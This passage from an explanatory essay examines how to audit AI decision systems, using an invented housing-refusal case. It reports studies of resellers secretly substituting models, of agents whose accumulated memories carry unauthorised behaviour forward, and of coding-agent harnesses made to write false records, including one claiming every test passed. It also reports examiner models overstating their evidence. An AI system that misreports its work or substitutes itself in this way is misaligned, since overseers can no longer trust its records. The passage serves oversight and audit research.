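These examples all rely on the company's own account, and anyone who doubts that account has to work from the outputs. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. They found 17 of these services used in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 connections from three of the services by comparing the answers with known models' characteristic patterns, and 45.83 per cent failed. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82 per cent through Google and about 37 per cent through the resellers.

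Zhang and colleagues caution that a match with another model's pattern supports a claim of substitution but doesn't prove it. A service that passes once may also behave differently on the next request. The findings for the three services can't be generalized to the other 14, let alone to an ordinary contractor.

A dishonest provider could save money more discreetly by replacing only some answers. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, designed a test for this. It runs the claimed model over each returned answer and measures how improbable the words are under that model, a quantity called surprisal. Each answer then gets a score:

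z = (actual surprisal − expected surprisal) ÷ standard deviation

If an answer's expected surprisal is 40, with a standard deviation of 5, and its actual surprisal is 58, its z-score is 3.6. Honest providers use different temperatures and other settings, which shift all the scores together. The test therefore finds the temperature at which the scores centre on zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. It flags the provider if there are more of these than honest settings would normally produce.

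Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 ordinary connections to two models. With 200 requests, the test wrongly flagged an honest connection at most 6.9 per cent of the time. When a substitute wrote 10 per cent of the answers, the test detected it at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. An audit cost less than 16 cents in provider charges. An earlier method, from Zhu, Ye and colleagues' *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), detected no substitution under comparable conditions, though Mei and colleagues adapted it and ran the comparison themselves.

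The test is poor at detecting substitutes that are closely related to the expected model. In one set-up, it caught the previous release of the same model at most 7 per cent of the time, even when that release wrote a quarter of the answers. The test also flagged a provider that openly adds its own system prompt, doing so in 79 per cent of audits with short answers and 99 per cent with longer ones, so a flag may mean different instructions rather than a different model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that dishonest providers could also recognise test questions and answer those with the real model.

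The ombudsman also can't send 200 requests to a model that has been retired, and neither can anyone else. In principle, API-TAIL could score old answers if the contractor had kept several hundred prompts and replies from that month. But it needs the claimed model's weights, which rules out closed models unless the company helps. It also scores answers as a batch, so it couldn't show which model wrote this applicant's refusal.

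### Running the system again

If the ombudsman somehow obtained every part in the table, they might naturally run the claim again to see whether the system refuses it, which is called replay. Engineers use it to find faults, and investigators can use it to look for causes by changing one part at a time.

The result may differ even if nothing has changed. Language models usually pick each word partly at random. Setting the temperature to zero removes this randomness by always taking the most probable word, but the probabilities can still vary slightly because computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

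A server handles many users' requests in batches, and its software may order the additions differently for different batch sizes. The probabilities for the housing refusal could therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at 14:03. The difference is usually too small to matter, but if two words are almost tied, it can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the letter then builds on a different word.

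Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, measured this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They gave a model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. They then made the serving software batch-invariant, so that it added numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. This made the software slower, because it could no longer choose the fastest method for each batch. In a test with a smaller model, the same work took 42 seconds instead of 26. A different type of chip or a new version of the software could still round differently, so an exact replay would also need the same chip type and software version.

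The housing run also depended on things outside the model. The tax register may now hold a corrected income figure, and the agency has added documents to its store since the refusal. A faithful replay has to use the register's saved response and the documents as they were at the time. It also has to reproduce the main model's timeout. If the main model answers promptly during the replay, the fallback model never runs, and the ombudsman tests a system that didn't write the refusal.

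Reading the record is separate from replaying the decision, and often easier. Interpretive continuity, as Tallam defines it, doesn't require perfect replay. The record can show that the system refused the claim without opening the landlord's letter, and this remains true even if the system approves the claim in every replay. Replay can show how consistently the system would have refused, which the record can't. If the system refuses in 98 of 100 replays, the original refusal probably wasn't luck. If it refuses in only 55, the applicant has good reason to complain about the system even if her file is in perfect order.

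### Retired models

Model companies retire old models because running them ties up expensive chips. Once a model is retired, customers can't replay anything that depended on it, however good their own records are.

A developer can keep a model's weights after retiring it. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. This keeps replay possible, but the weights are of little use to an ombudsman unless the company also agrees to run them, with suitable serving software and chips. An agency that didn't want to depend on the company's cooperation or survival could use an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and keep its own copy with the harness and the prompts.

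Sometimes a customer can't name the version it used. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) used an OpenAI embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers so that software can compare meanings. Tallam found that OpenAI offered no dated version to cite, and planned to archive the numbers so that others could check the calculations without the model. The housing system's retrieval layer may well use an embedding model too, and its saved relevance scores would be useful for the same reason.

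### Agents that change themselves

People change AI systems, but some agents also change themselves by storing memories, editing their own instructions or, more rarely, helping to retrain themselves. *Layered Mutability* describes five layers at which an agent can change: its original training, the later training that shapes its behaviour, its written self-description, its memory, and weight updates made while it is in use.

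Tallam's concern is that the easiest layers to inspect are often not the ones that matter most. The paper expresses this as a score for how hard a layer is to govern:

g = μc(1 − r) ÷ (o + ε)

Here μ is how often the layer changes, c is how strongly it affects behaviour, r is how easily someone can reverse the change, o is how easily someone can observe it, and ε is a small constant that avoids division by zero. With Tallam's illustrative values, memory scores 0.61 and the self-description only 0.02, although the self-description changes more often. Nobody has measured these values in a real agent.

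A small experiment tested what happens when someone reverses only the visible change. Tallam gave GPT-4.1 mini a cautious self-description, then replaced it with a decisive one and let the agent build up memories. Tallam then restored the cautious description but kept the memories. A second model scored the agent's answers to five workplace tasks for decisiveness. The average was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 after the change and 5.4 after the restoration. About two-thirds of the shift therefore remained, since (5.4 − 2.0) ÷ (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

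Five tasks and one model family are thin evidence. Tallam's follow-up pilot used GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten tasks, without a model as judge. Between 78 and 95 per cent of the measured change remained, depending on the model and the measure. But any extra text in a prompt can change an answer, and the pilot had no condition that restored the description and cleared the memory, so it can't show that the memories carried the old behaviour forward. According to the paper, resetting both would give the model exactly the same input as at the start. This is encouraging for record-keeping, because if an agent's weights stay fixed, saved copies of its instructions and memory would capture these changes.

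Suppose the housing system has added 400 notes to its memory since the refusal. Whether it is still the system under review depends on what the ombudsman wants to know. To judge the refusal, the ombudsman needs the system as it was at 14:03, and tests of today's version help only if the relevant parts are the same. To find out whether other applicants are still at risk, the ombudsman needs to test today's version.

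It is harder to say whether the agency's original approval still covers the changed system. Tallam worries about small, reasonable updates that add up to behaviour nobody authorised. One of the 400 notes might advise that second letters from landlords usually repeat the first. That note may have been sensible after the claim that prompted it, but it could lead the system to ignore the kind of letter that mattered here. Seeking a new approval for every note would be impractical. The agency could rerun the cases it used for the original approval, with the current memory loaded, and seek a new approval if the decisions change.

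The same test would be useful if the agency told the ombudsman it had fixed the system by restoring its original instructions. Unless the agency had also dealt with the notes, the system could still be passing over landlords' letters.

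## What a record must contain to settle a question

Suppose the agency replies that it has cleared the notes too. To check this, the ombudsman needs a record showing that the notes were cleared from the system that decides housing claims. An entry such as "400 items removed, 16:10" isn't enough, because the items could have come from that system's memory or from a backup that nobody uses.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) offers a general test for whether a record can settle a yes-or-no question about a particular event, such as whether a person could have stopped a decision. The test doesn't apply to judgements about behaviour across many cases, such as whether a system is fair or robust.

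By Janssen's definition, a record answers a question if some procedure can work out the true answer from its contents in every case the question covers. A record fails if two runs could leave identical entries even though the answer is yes for one and no for the other. Any procedure would receive the same input for both runs, so it would get one of them wrong.

Under Janssen's criterion, a record must label events with the categories the law uses, such as "protected data" or "external recipient". It must also contain the relation that determines the answer, for example that one text came from another, or that a permission was still valid when an agent used it.

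### Two permitted acts and a possible breach

Janssen's main example involves two AI agents in one organisation. Agent A is allowed to read a deal room, a store of confidential documents about a planned transaction. Agent B is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. An information barrier is supposed to keep the contents of the deal room from the traders, who could otherwise profit from them illegally.

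Suppose the log shows that agent A read a merger file at 10:02 and agent B messaged the desk at 10:09, both with permission. A may have left a summary of the file in a shared memory that the log doesn't cover, and B may have used it in the message. Or B may have written the message entirely from public news. The log would be the same either way, so it can't show whether the information barrier held. Stricter permission checks wouldn't help, because the rules allowed both actions.

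Links from the merger file to the summary and from the summary to the message would supply the missing connection. But the links alone would show only that text from document 118 reached address 40. The record must also label document 118 as belonging to the deal room and address 40 as belonging to the trading desk.

Computer scientists have a stricter version of the barrier, called noninterference, which requires B's messages to be the same whatever A has read. This compares possible runs, so an ordinary log of one run can't establish it. Taint tracking is more practical. It labels everything from the deal room and anything the agents make from it, so the record of a single run can show whether labelled material reached the desk.

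However, Janssen notes that labels can get lost in summaries that drop the link to their source, in opaque tools, when employees copy text from one screen to another, and in a model's internal state. Labels can also be added wrongly. A cautious tracking system would label the message even if B ignored the summary in its instructions.

Janssen works through three other questions in the same way. All four have a counterpart in the housing case.

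| Question | What the contractor's log shows | What the record must add |
|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the agency's control? | The harness sent text to a model | That the text included payslips, and that the model ran on another company's computers |
| Could a person have intervened? | The clerk approved the draft after six seconds | That he had the power to reject it, and how long he had to do so |
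| Did the barrier around the closed documents hold? | The system searched, then drafted a letter | Which documents were closed, and which texts the draft drew on |
| Was the authority to query the tax register valid? | A query at 14:02 succeeded | Who granted access, for what purpose, and whether it had ended by then |

### How much the criterion proves

Janssen claims only that typing and relation are necessary. A record with both can still be false or incomplete, and a log may satisfy the EU AI Act's duty to record events without them.

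The necessity claim is nearly true by definition, because nobody can tell whether protected data crossed a boundary without knowing which data are protected and where the boundary is. The more interesting claim is that the records institutions keep lack this information. Janssen accepts that the criterion may be trivial if those records already contain it.

Janssen has published a protocol for an experiment that could help here. Three panels of experts in data protection, audit and related fields would judge the same cases from EU enforcement of automated decision-making. One panel would get only an action log, another the log plus links showing what came from what, and the third a record with both links and legal types. The experts could answer yes, no or "cannot determine from this record". If the panel with the bare log did as well as the panel with the full record on questions about relations,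 the criterion would be false or trivial in that setting. Recruitment was still pending in the July 2026 version, and no results seem to have appeared since.

Courts also accept less certainty than Janssen's definition requires. In most civil cases, a fact only has to be more likely than not. If agent B's message had quoted the exact unannounced price from the merger file, a judge could reasonably find that the barrier had failed, even with no recorded link between the message and the file. Janssen writes that a record without typing and relation can raise a suspicion but can't establish a finding, which seems too strong as a description of what courts do. The criterion is more useful to someone designing a record, who can decide in advance to include what a judge would otherwise have to infer.

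### Five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues come to a similar view from auditing. They argue that each of the auditor's five questions, listed earlier, depends on a different property of the system:

- **Action recoverability** is having the actions that matter on record, in enough detail to reconstruct them. An entry for a database call that omits the query and the answer covers the action but doesn't make it recoverable.
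- **Lifecycle coverage** is having the phases of the run on record, including retries, fallbacks and approvals.
- **Policy checkability** is having enough information to decide whether the system followed a given rule.
- **Responsibility attribution** is being able to follow an action back through the tools and agents to whoever started it.
- **Evidence integrity** is protection against undetected changes.

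Their most useful result concerns rules that a computer can check. Checking such a rule has three possible outcomes: the system complied, it broke the rule, or the record doesn't allow a decision. If even one field that the rule needs is missing from every relevant step of the record, the outcome is undecidable, however many events the record contains.

Suppose the agency requires a clerk to open the tenancy agreement before approving a refusal. If the record has no field for opening a document, nobody can use it to check the rule for any claim, and logging ten times as many events in the same format would not help. Nian and colleagues say this isn't a deep result, since it follows almost directly from what it means for a rule to need a field. But it means a contractor who leaves out one field to save space can make a whole class of rules uncheckable without noticing. The result applies only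 to the record in question. The agency's case system might have its own list of opened documents, and adding that list to the record could make the rule checkable.

The framework covers rules about structure, such as "this tool needs prior approval", but not yet rules that depend on meaning, such as a ban on disclosing anything that could identify a customer. Nian and colleagues also have no formal proof that five dimensions are enough. They consider interpretability as a possible sixth and conclude that the measure of how many required fields survive largely captures it. The contractor's code "FB2" suggests otherwise, because the field for the model can survive even when the ombudsman can't tell what it means.

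### What the three figures show

Nian and colleagues support their case with three sets of measurements, each from a tool that they developed themselves.

A program that scans source code reported 617 security findings in six open-source agent projects. It rated 269 of them critical, and 64 per cent involved tools that accept unchecked input from a language model. Nian and colleagues use these findings as indirect evidence, reasoning that insecure systems are unlikely to produce trustworthy records. The scan didn't test whether anyone could reconstruct a run. Only 134 findings, about 22 per cent, were in the program's highest confidence tier. The six projects are all public and some are research code, so the results can't show how commercial systems compare.

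A program called Aegis intercepts each tool call, checks it against policy, then allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person, and writes a signed record. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and over 1,000 consecutive calls, 99 per cent of the delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. A run with twenty tool calls would typically take about a sixth of a second longer, which hardly matters when a model needs between one and thirty seconds to respond. This software delay is therefore a weak reason not to keep such records. The figures exclude the wait for a person's approval, the cost of storage and the work of deciding which rules to check.

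Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly blocked 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, it would block 120 calls a day in a system that makes 10,000 harmless ones. Aegis only partly recorded who was responsible, because it captured the immediate caller but not the full chain of delegation. The ombudsman would see that the sub-agent queried the tax register but might not learn which clerk's case prompted the query.

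The third tool deals with missing logs. While several agents write a joint text, it slightly shifts each agent's choice of words in a pattern that depends on a secret key. Someone with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote which part. With four to six agents, the tool correctly attributed 82 to 87 per cent of the text's tokens (the small units of text that models process). In a harder test that removed all agent identifiers, it scored 21.5 to 24.5 per cent on attribution, compared with at most 4.2 per cent for other methods.

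This could help if the contractor had lost its log and the refusal had several authors. But someone has to plant the pattern while the agents are writing, so it can't help with an old letter written without it. It also can't recover an approval, a permission setting or a document that the system never read. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully audited any deployed system.

### Mistaking a full folder for an answer

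Even a reviewer who knows all this may wrongly assume that a signed log is enough. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tests how often simple checks wrongly pass insufficient records. The benchmark has 64 invented cases in eight formats, including provenance graphs, delegation tokens and firewall logs. Each format has one complete case and seven damaged ones, made for example by removing the delegation, the policy or the intermediate steps, so only eight cases are sufficient.

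| Check | Cases it accepts | Wrongly accepted | Share of all 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a trace? | 56 | 48 | 75% |
| Does the record fit a valid format? | 56 | 48 | 75% |
| Is there a ledger or signed entry? | 40 | 32 | 50% |
| Are four standard types of document all present? | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| Does the record pass the rules for its own format? | 8 | 0 | 0% |

The first three checks accepted every case in which the delegation was missing or two identities conflicted. The percentages depend on how Solozobov built the set, where accepting every case would be wrong 87.5 per cent of the time, so they don't show how often real records are deficient.

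The last two rows are awkward for Solozobov's argument that reviewers should examine each property of a decision separately. The scorer built to do this made no false claims of sufficiency, but neither did the two stricter checks, and it classified only 56 per cent of the individual properties correctly. Solozobov, an independent researcher, designed the framework, the benchmark and the scorer, and rules written into the benchmark produced the correct answers. The results support the warning against accepting any log that happens to exist, but they don't show that a property-by-property review is the only remedy.

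### Joining records across components

A typed record still has to connect entries that different programs wrote. The W3C's PROV standards, which earlier supplied a definition of provenance, do this with a graph of things, activities and the people or software responsible. Part of the housing refusal would look like this:

- refusal letter → *wasGeneratedBy* → drafting step
- drafting step → *used* → tenancy agreement
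- rent figure → *wasDerivedFrom* → tenancy agreement
- drafting step → *wasAssociatedWith* → fallback model

A reader can start from the rent figure and follow the links back to the document it came from. PROV keeps *used* and *wasDerivedFrom* separate because, although the drafting step used five documents, each sentence of the letter may have come from only some of them. Someone has to record each derivation separately, and when a language model does the drafting, the derivations are often the hardest part of the record to establish.

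PROV has no built-in categories for housing law, so the agency would have to add its own. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, also notes that PROV lacks a record of human overrides and quotes earlier work that found no specific way to express the motive for an action. No step used the landlord's letter, so it wouldn't appear in the graph unless someone added it on purpose.

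OpenTelemetry, whose field names came up earlier, joins records as a run happens. Its basic unit is the span, a timed entry for one piece of work such as a search or a model call. Each span has its own number, the number of the span that started it, and a number shared by the whole request. Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026), in *TRACCIA*, describe the result as a tree, in which a reader can follow a faulty output back to the step that caused it. (OpenTelemetry calls this whole tree a "trace", a narrower meaning than any data a component leaves behind.)

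In the housing run, the harness would open one span for the claim, with spans under it for the search, the register query, the failed call to the main model and the successful call to the fallback. To extend the tree to the tax office, the harness would have to send the shared number with its query, and the tax office would have to store it. The clerk's approval would probably fall outside the tree, because he gave it in a different program that did not have the number.

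The OpenTelemetry standard recommends naming the span for a model call after the operation and the model that the harness requested, which may not be the model that answered.

Shared field names make records easier to compare, but the names have been changing. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* has separate conventions for several model companies and for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools. According to a version history by the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.37 renamed the field for the AI provider, and version 1.40 added a span for retrieval. An auditor who searched several years of logs for the new provider field would miss every older entry. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article on the software company TrueFoundry's site, that the separate repository for these conventions still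 had no official release on 21 August 2026.

Some companies build compliance products on these spans. Naik and colleagues describe one made by their employer, Algen.AI, that adds safety checks and digital fingerprints and arranges the results by article of the EU AI Act. This makes a regulator's file easier to assemble, but labeling a span with an article number doesn't show that the span contains the fact the article is about.

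Ojewale and colleagues want organisations along the supply chain to use shared identifiers and event formats, so that each can keep its own records and still contribute to a common history. They also want approvals, waivers and the reasons for them recorded as separate entries alongside the technical data, rather than left in emails.

### What it took to join the records of the US stock market

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, an event known as the flash crash. Orders had passed through many brokers and exchanges, and no single system held all the records. Staff of the two federal market regulators published their full report almost five months later.

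In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the industry to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a central record of securities orders. Brokers began reporting to it in 2020. They and the exchanges report each step in handling an order, including when they receive, pass on, change, cancel or execute it. When one firm passes an order to another, both report the same identifier for the handover. The central system matches the two reports at each handover to link the customer's order to the trade. Other codes connect orders from the same customer at different brokers. Brokers must keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time. The system returns reports that don't match so that firms can correct them.

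Estimates published in 2016 put the cost of all this to the industry at about $2.4 billion to set up and $1.7 billion a year to run. The central system's budget for 2024 was close to $250 million. Critics also objected to a single database of investors' personal details, and in February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring names, addresses and birth years for most individual customers. In July 2025 a federal appeals court set aside the SEC's arrangement for sharing the costs between exchanges and brokers.

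The matching method would suit the housing system well. The harness could attach a random code to the register query, and both the contractor and the tax office could store the code. The tax office would learn nothing about the claim from the code, but the ombudsman could use it to match the two entries with certainty.

The political side is harder to copy. The SEC could order every broker and exchange to report in the same format. Nobody has comparable power over all of the agency, its contractor, a foreign model company and the tax office, so the agency would have to negotiate the code into each contract. Share orders are also much more uniform than housing decisions, so a common format for them is easier to agree on.

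### A receipt for the refusal

To account for one refusal, the agency could write a receipt, a short structured record of one consequential event, linked to the episode it belongs to. This doesn't require a national database. Solozobov's decision schema, a useful starting point, groups a decision's record into the information available, the logic applied, the other systems involved, signs of the decision's quality, any human override, and the time. The receipt below combines these with Tallam's fields for an episode. Its details are invented, like the rest of the case.

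| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event and legal type | Final refusal of an application for housing support |
| Links | Claim number, run number, and the matching code stored by the tax office |
| Requester | The applicant asked for support, and the claims office asked the system for a draft decision |
| Authority | The agency's power to decide claims, the clerk's delegated authority, and the main agent's permission to draft but not to issue |
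| Access to the tax register | Permission for one income check for this claim, valid at 14:02 |
| Used | Application form, tenancy agreement, two payslips, bank statement and the register's income figure, with saved copies |
| Allowed but unused | Landlord's letter, last year's decision |
| Closed | Sealed entry naming two documents and the rule that closed them |
| What ran | Main model until the timeout at 14:03, then the fallback model, with exact versions, instructions, settings and memory notes |
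| Approval of the fallback | Number of the earlier decision that let this model write refusals |
| Sources of key facts | Rent from the tenancy agreement, income from the tax register |
| Policy check | Rule that every refusal goes to a clerk, with its version; result: sent to clerk |
| Human review | Clerk's user name; draft opened and approved at 14:05, six seconds apart; buttons for "approve" and "return"; no documents opened from this screen |
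| Known gaps | No record of documents opened in other programs |
| Protection | Fingerprint of this receipt and of the one before it |

The entry for unused documents is easy to produce here because the applicant's file held only nine documents. A system that searches millions of pages couldn't list every document it didn't use. Its designers would have to decide in advance which unused documents to list, such as those in the applicant's own file, and state that limit on the receipt.

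With this receipt in hand, the ombudsman could settle several questions at once and would know where to look for others.

| The ombudsman's question | Does the receipt settle it? |
|---|---|
| Did the system read the landlord's letter, and was it allowed to? | Yes. It was allowed to read the letter and didn't |
| Which model wrote the refusal, and who let it do so? | Yes, by following the link to the earlier decision |
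| Was the income check within the agency's authority? | Yes, if the entry for access is accurate |
| Could the clerk have sent the draft back? | Partly. He had a button for it, but his managers may have discouraged its use |
| Did he review the claim? | Partly. He opened nothing from that screen but may have read the file elsewhere |
| Would the landlord's letter have changed the result? | No. Someone would have to test that or decide the claim again |
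| Do clerks at the agency generally review refusals? | No. That takes thousands of receipts with the same fields |

In *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, Solozobov (2026) distinguishes between repeating a decision and judging whether it was appropriate, for instance whether the right information was available. Many logs hold enough for the first but not the second, which helps explain the gaps. The receipt lists unused and closed documents to help reviewers judge the decision. Solozobov also accepts that records alone can't distinguish a genuine human review from a ceremonial one.

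Full receipts for every step would be excessive. Solozobov proposes brief entries for all events, fuller ones for events that cross some threshold, and complete ones for high-stakes decisions. A refusal of housing support would probably qualify for a complete entry. The agency should set the threshold carefully, because a claim that looks routine at the time can end up in court a year later.

Receipts would also make such cases easier to review in the governance workspace, where the agency settles them. A reviewer could read the receipt first and check the underlying files only for disputed entries. The applicant's objection and the ombudsman's finding could then be filed under the same case number without altering the original receipt.

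### Questions that nobody foresaw

A fixed list of fields can contain only what its designers thought to include. Nian and colleagues' result implies that a question that needs a missing field may be undecidable for every past case. Even a thorough design can leave out something important. The flash crash prompted the creation of the Consolidated Audit Trail, which covers shares and options but not futures, even though the official report gave a large sale of stock-index futures a central role in the crash.

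Suppose a tenants' group says two years later that the housing system often overlooks documents photographed with phones. The landlord's letter was one of these. The receipt lists it as unused but has no field for file type. The agency couldn't check this claim from receipts alone, but if it had also kept the files, it could look up every unused document and count the photographs.

This is a good argument for treating the receipt as an index to the fuller record, not as a replacement for it. In *LEDGER*, Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) built a system along these lines for reviewing the work of coding agents. It saves the transcript of a session unchanged. A language model then groups the entries into steps and adds typed links, such as "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reviewer can start from the agent's final claim, follow the links to the test or file behind it, and then open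 the original entry. If the links are wrong, or a new question requires different ones, someone can rebuild them from the same transcript.

Kim and colleagues tried the graph on two tasks. In one, an agent added a function to a software library, and its tests passed. It then checked how similar functions handled missing data, added a safeguard and ran the tests again. The finished code didn't show these two stages, but the graph kept them separate, so a reviewer could see which test covered which part. Both tasks were demonstrations, and Kim and colleagues didn't measure whether reviewers found errors faster or more reliably. They also warn that the model's links can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so the interface keeps the original entries in view.

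If the agency keeps every raw file, it also keeps the applicant's payslips, which it may have a legal duty to delete. The files would still lack anything that no component captured, such as a manager telling the clerk over lunch to stop sending drafts back.

The agency can still add a field when a new question comes up, and Solozobov's schema allows such extensions. Each receipt should then state which version of the field list it follows, so that nobody mistakes a blank in a receipt older than the field for a finding.

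## Whether the record can be believed

A receipt can have an entry in every field and still be false. The contractor's harness wrote most of the receipt for the housing refusal. Suppose it recorded that the main model timed out at 14:03, when the model had answered in time and the harness had lost the answer. The ombudsman would then have a complete, clearly labelled record of a timeout that didn't happen.

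The fingerprints on the receipt wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the harness calculated them from the false entry. They show only that nobody has changed the entry since. A digital signature could stop the contractor from later denying that its harness recorded a timeout, but it also couldn't show that a timeout occurred.

In the preprint *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a program that lets a language model edit code, and then made aider write false records. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a paragraph the model never wrote, claiming that every test had passed. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

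### Sixteen frameworks, one writer each

Dai and colleagues also audited sixteen frameworks for building or running coding agents and found that none keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three keep a log that the software only adds to, and one of these has a checksum, a kind of fingerprint, but the software calculates it itself. The other thirteen keep no such log.

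A language model carried out the audit and had to cite a file and line number for each verdict. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and gave partial credit on the last. People rechecked some of the audit's other findings but not this one. The audit covered only frameworks with public source code, which excluded closed products such as Claude Code. All sixteen are for programming, so the contractor's housing software could be better or worse.

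### How well readers judged the records

For the main experiment, Dai and colleagues ran five of these harnesses on fourteen programming tasks. Eight tasks recreated failures from real software incidents, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems. Each harness tried each task twice, for at most seven minutes, using Claude Sonnet 5, which made 140 primary runs. The researchers then repeated all 140 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and repeated the 84 runs from three of the harnesses with GPT-5.5.

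Three language models then served as examiners. Each read the record of one run at a time, along with two items the harness hadn't written: the output of the failing test before the run, and the changes made to the code by the end of the run. The examiner had to list the agent's steps, name the fault in the code and quote the passages it relied on. A separate program labelled each quoted passage with its author.

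A passage counted as corroborated if it was anything other than the agent's own words. In one record, a tool's output confirms that a test file is unchanged, and the agent then writes "All checks pass". Only the tool's output counts as corroborated, because "All checks pass" is the agent's description of its own work. This standard is lenient, because the harness also recorded the tool's output.

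| Examiner | Named the fault | Evidence it called corroborated | Evidence that was corroborated | Evidence from outside the harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 87% | 69% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74% | 96% | 41% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 94% | 48% | 16% |

The records were useful. With only the finished code, the examiners named the fault in 17, 14 and 3 per cent of runs. Some of the improvement came from the two outside items. With those and no record, Claude named the fault in 64 per cent of runs. Five people who each read one record per task named the fault by majority in 11 of the 14 tasks.

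But all three models overstated how well their evidence was corroborated, by 18, 55 and 46 percentage points. Before the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers predicted that Claude's gap there would be at least 10 points, and it was 30. Human annotators agreed with the labelling program on 82 of 100 passages. When they disagreed with it about who had written a passage, they usually took the stricter view, which would widen the gap. The figures in the last column are low partly because the design gave the examiners only two outside items to quote.

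An ombudsman who used a model to read the contractor's log could get the right answer but a misleading account of how well the evidence supported it. For example, the model might cite the harness's note that "a clerk reviewed the draft" as confirmation that the review happened.

### Spotting an altered record

The researchers next copied 115 of the primary records and made one change to each copy, either removing an entry, changing one or adding a false one. The examiners and a panel of twenty people then judged altered and original copies separately, with three people reading each copy.

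| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Original copies called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Human panel, by majority | 37% | 10% |

Gemini's 85 per cent detection rate comes with many false alarms. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 records and someone has altered 100 of them. Gemini would flag about 85 of the altered records and 375 of the sound ones, so fewer than one in five of its warnings would be right. About half of Claude's warnings would be right, but it would miss 51 of the altered records.

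The researchers revised their method of altering the text until another Claude session, shown both copies side by side, couldn't reliably pick the altered one. Readers would probably be better at spotting clumsier changes.

The wording of the question also mattered. When asked whether aider's false records were faithful accounts, Claude objected to the invented paragraph in all 14. When asked only what had happened, it quoted the same paragraph as the agent's own report in all 14. Neither wording would help much with missing entries. DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 11 of the 14 honest ones. A missing reply may leave no inconsistency to notice, such as an invented claim about tests in a record that contains no test results.

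### The tool calls that SWE-agent left out

Records can also be incomplete without anyone tampering with them. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per turn. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent three calls in a single reply. SWE-agent rejected the reply and requested a single call, which the model then sent. The saved record contains only that call and its result, not the original reply or the rejection.

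According to Dai and colleagues, in 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the record lacked tool calls that the model had made. The calls were missing either for this reason or because the harness rejected part of a call. Their automatic comparison, described below, reported missing calls in 15 of those 19 records. They used SWE-agent as its developers released it. Across all 365 unaltered records in the study, they found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

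The refused calls never ran, so the record may still be right about what the agent did, but it is wrong about what the model tried to do. Suppose the fallback model had asked for the landlord's letter and last year's decision in one reply, and the contractor's harness had refused the reply in the same way. The ombudsman would see that the letter went unread and might conclude that the model never asked for it, and so blame the model instead of the harness.

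### A second account of the same run

The researchers found these gaps because they had a second writer, a process outside the harness that separately records the same run. A harness has to call a model and act on the computer where it works, so the second writer records at those two points. All traffic with the model goes through a relay, which copies every request and reply. Other software on the computer logs each program that starts, whether it reported success or failure, and each file that changes. The harness can't edit this second record, which the paper calls a ledger.

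A program then compares the two accounts. An entry that appears only in the ledger means the harness left something out of the record, while the harness may have invented or changed any entry found only in the record. For the housing claim, the comparison might look like this.

| Entry | In the ledger | In the harness's record | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model's reply at 14:03 | Yes | No | Omission |
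| Fallback model's draft | Yes | Yes, same words | Match |
| Fallback model's statement that it checked for corrections to the rent | No | Yes | Invented or changed |

The program looks for the same words in both accounts, so it doesn't have to judge whether an entry seems plausible. This check is more useful than giving a reader both accounts. When examiners received the ledger along with the record of a primary run, the rate at which they named the fault changed by no more than two points. The researchers didn't test whether the ledger would help examiners find alterations.

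Some entries legitimately have no match, such as status messages that the harness never sends to the model, so each record format needs a short list of exemptions.

| Test | Alterations reported | Sound records flagged as containing false entries |
|---|---|---|
| False records written by aider | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 comparable records |
| Primary runs, with the originals available | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
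| DeepSeek runs, one record at a time | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 of 115 with exemptions added later |
| GPT-5.5 runs, with all rules fixed first | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

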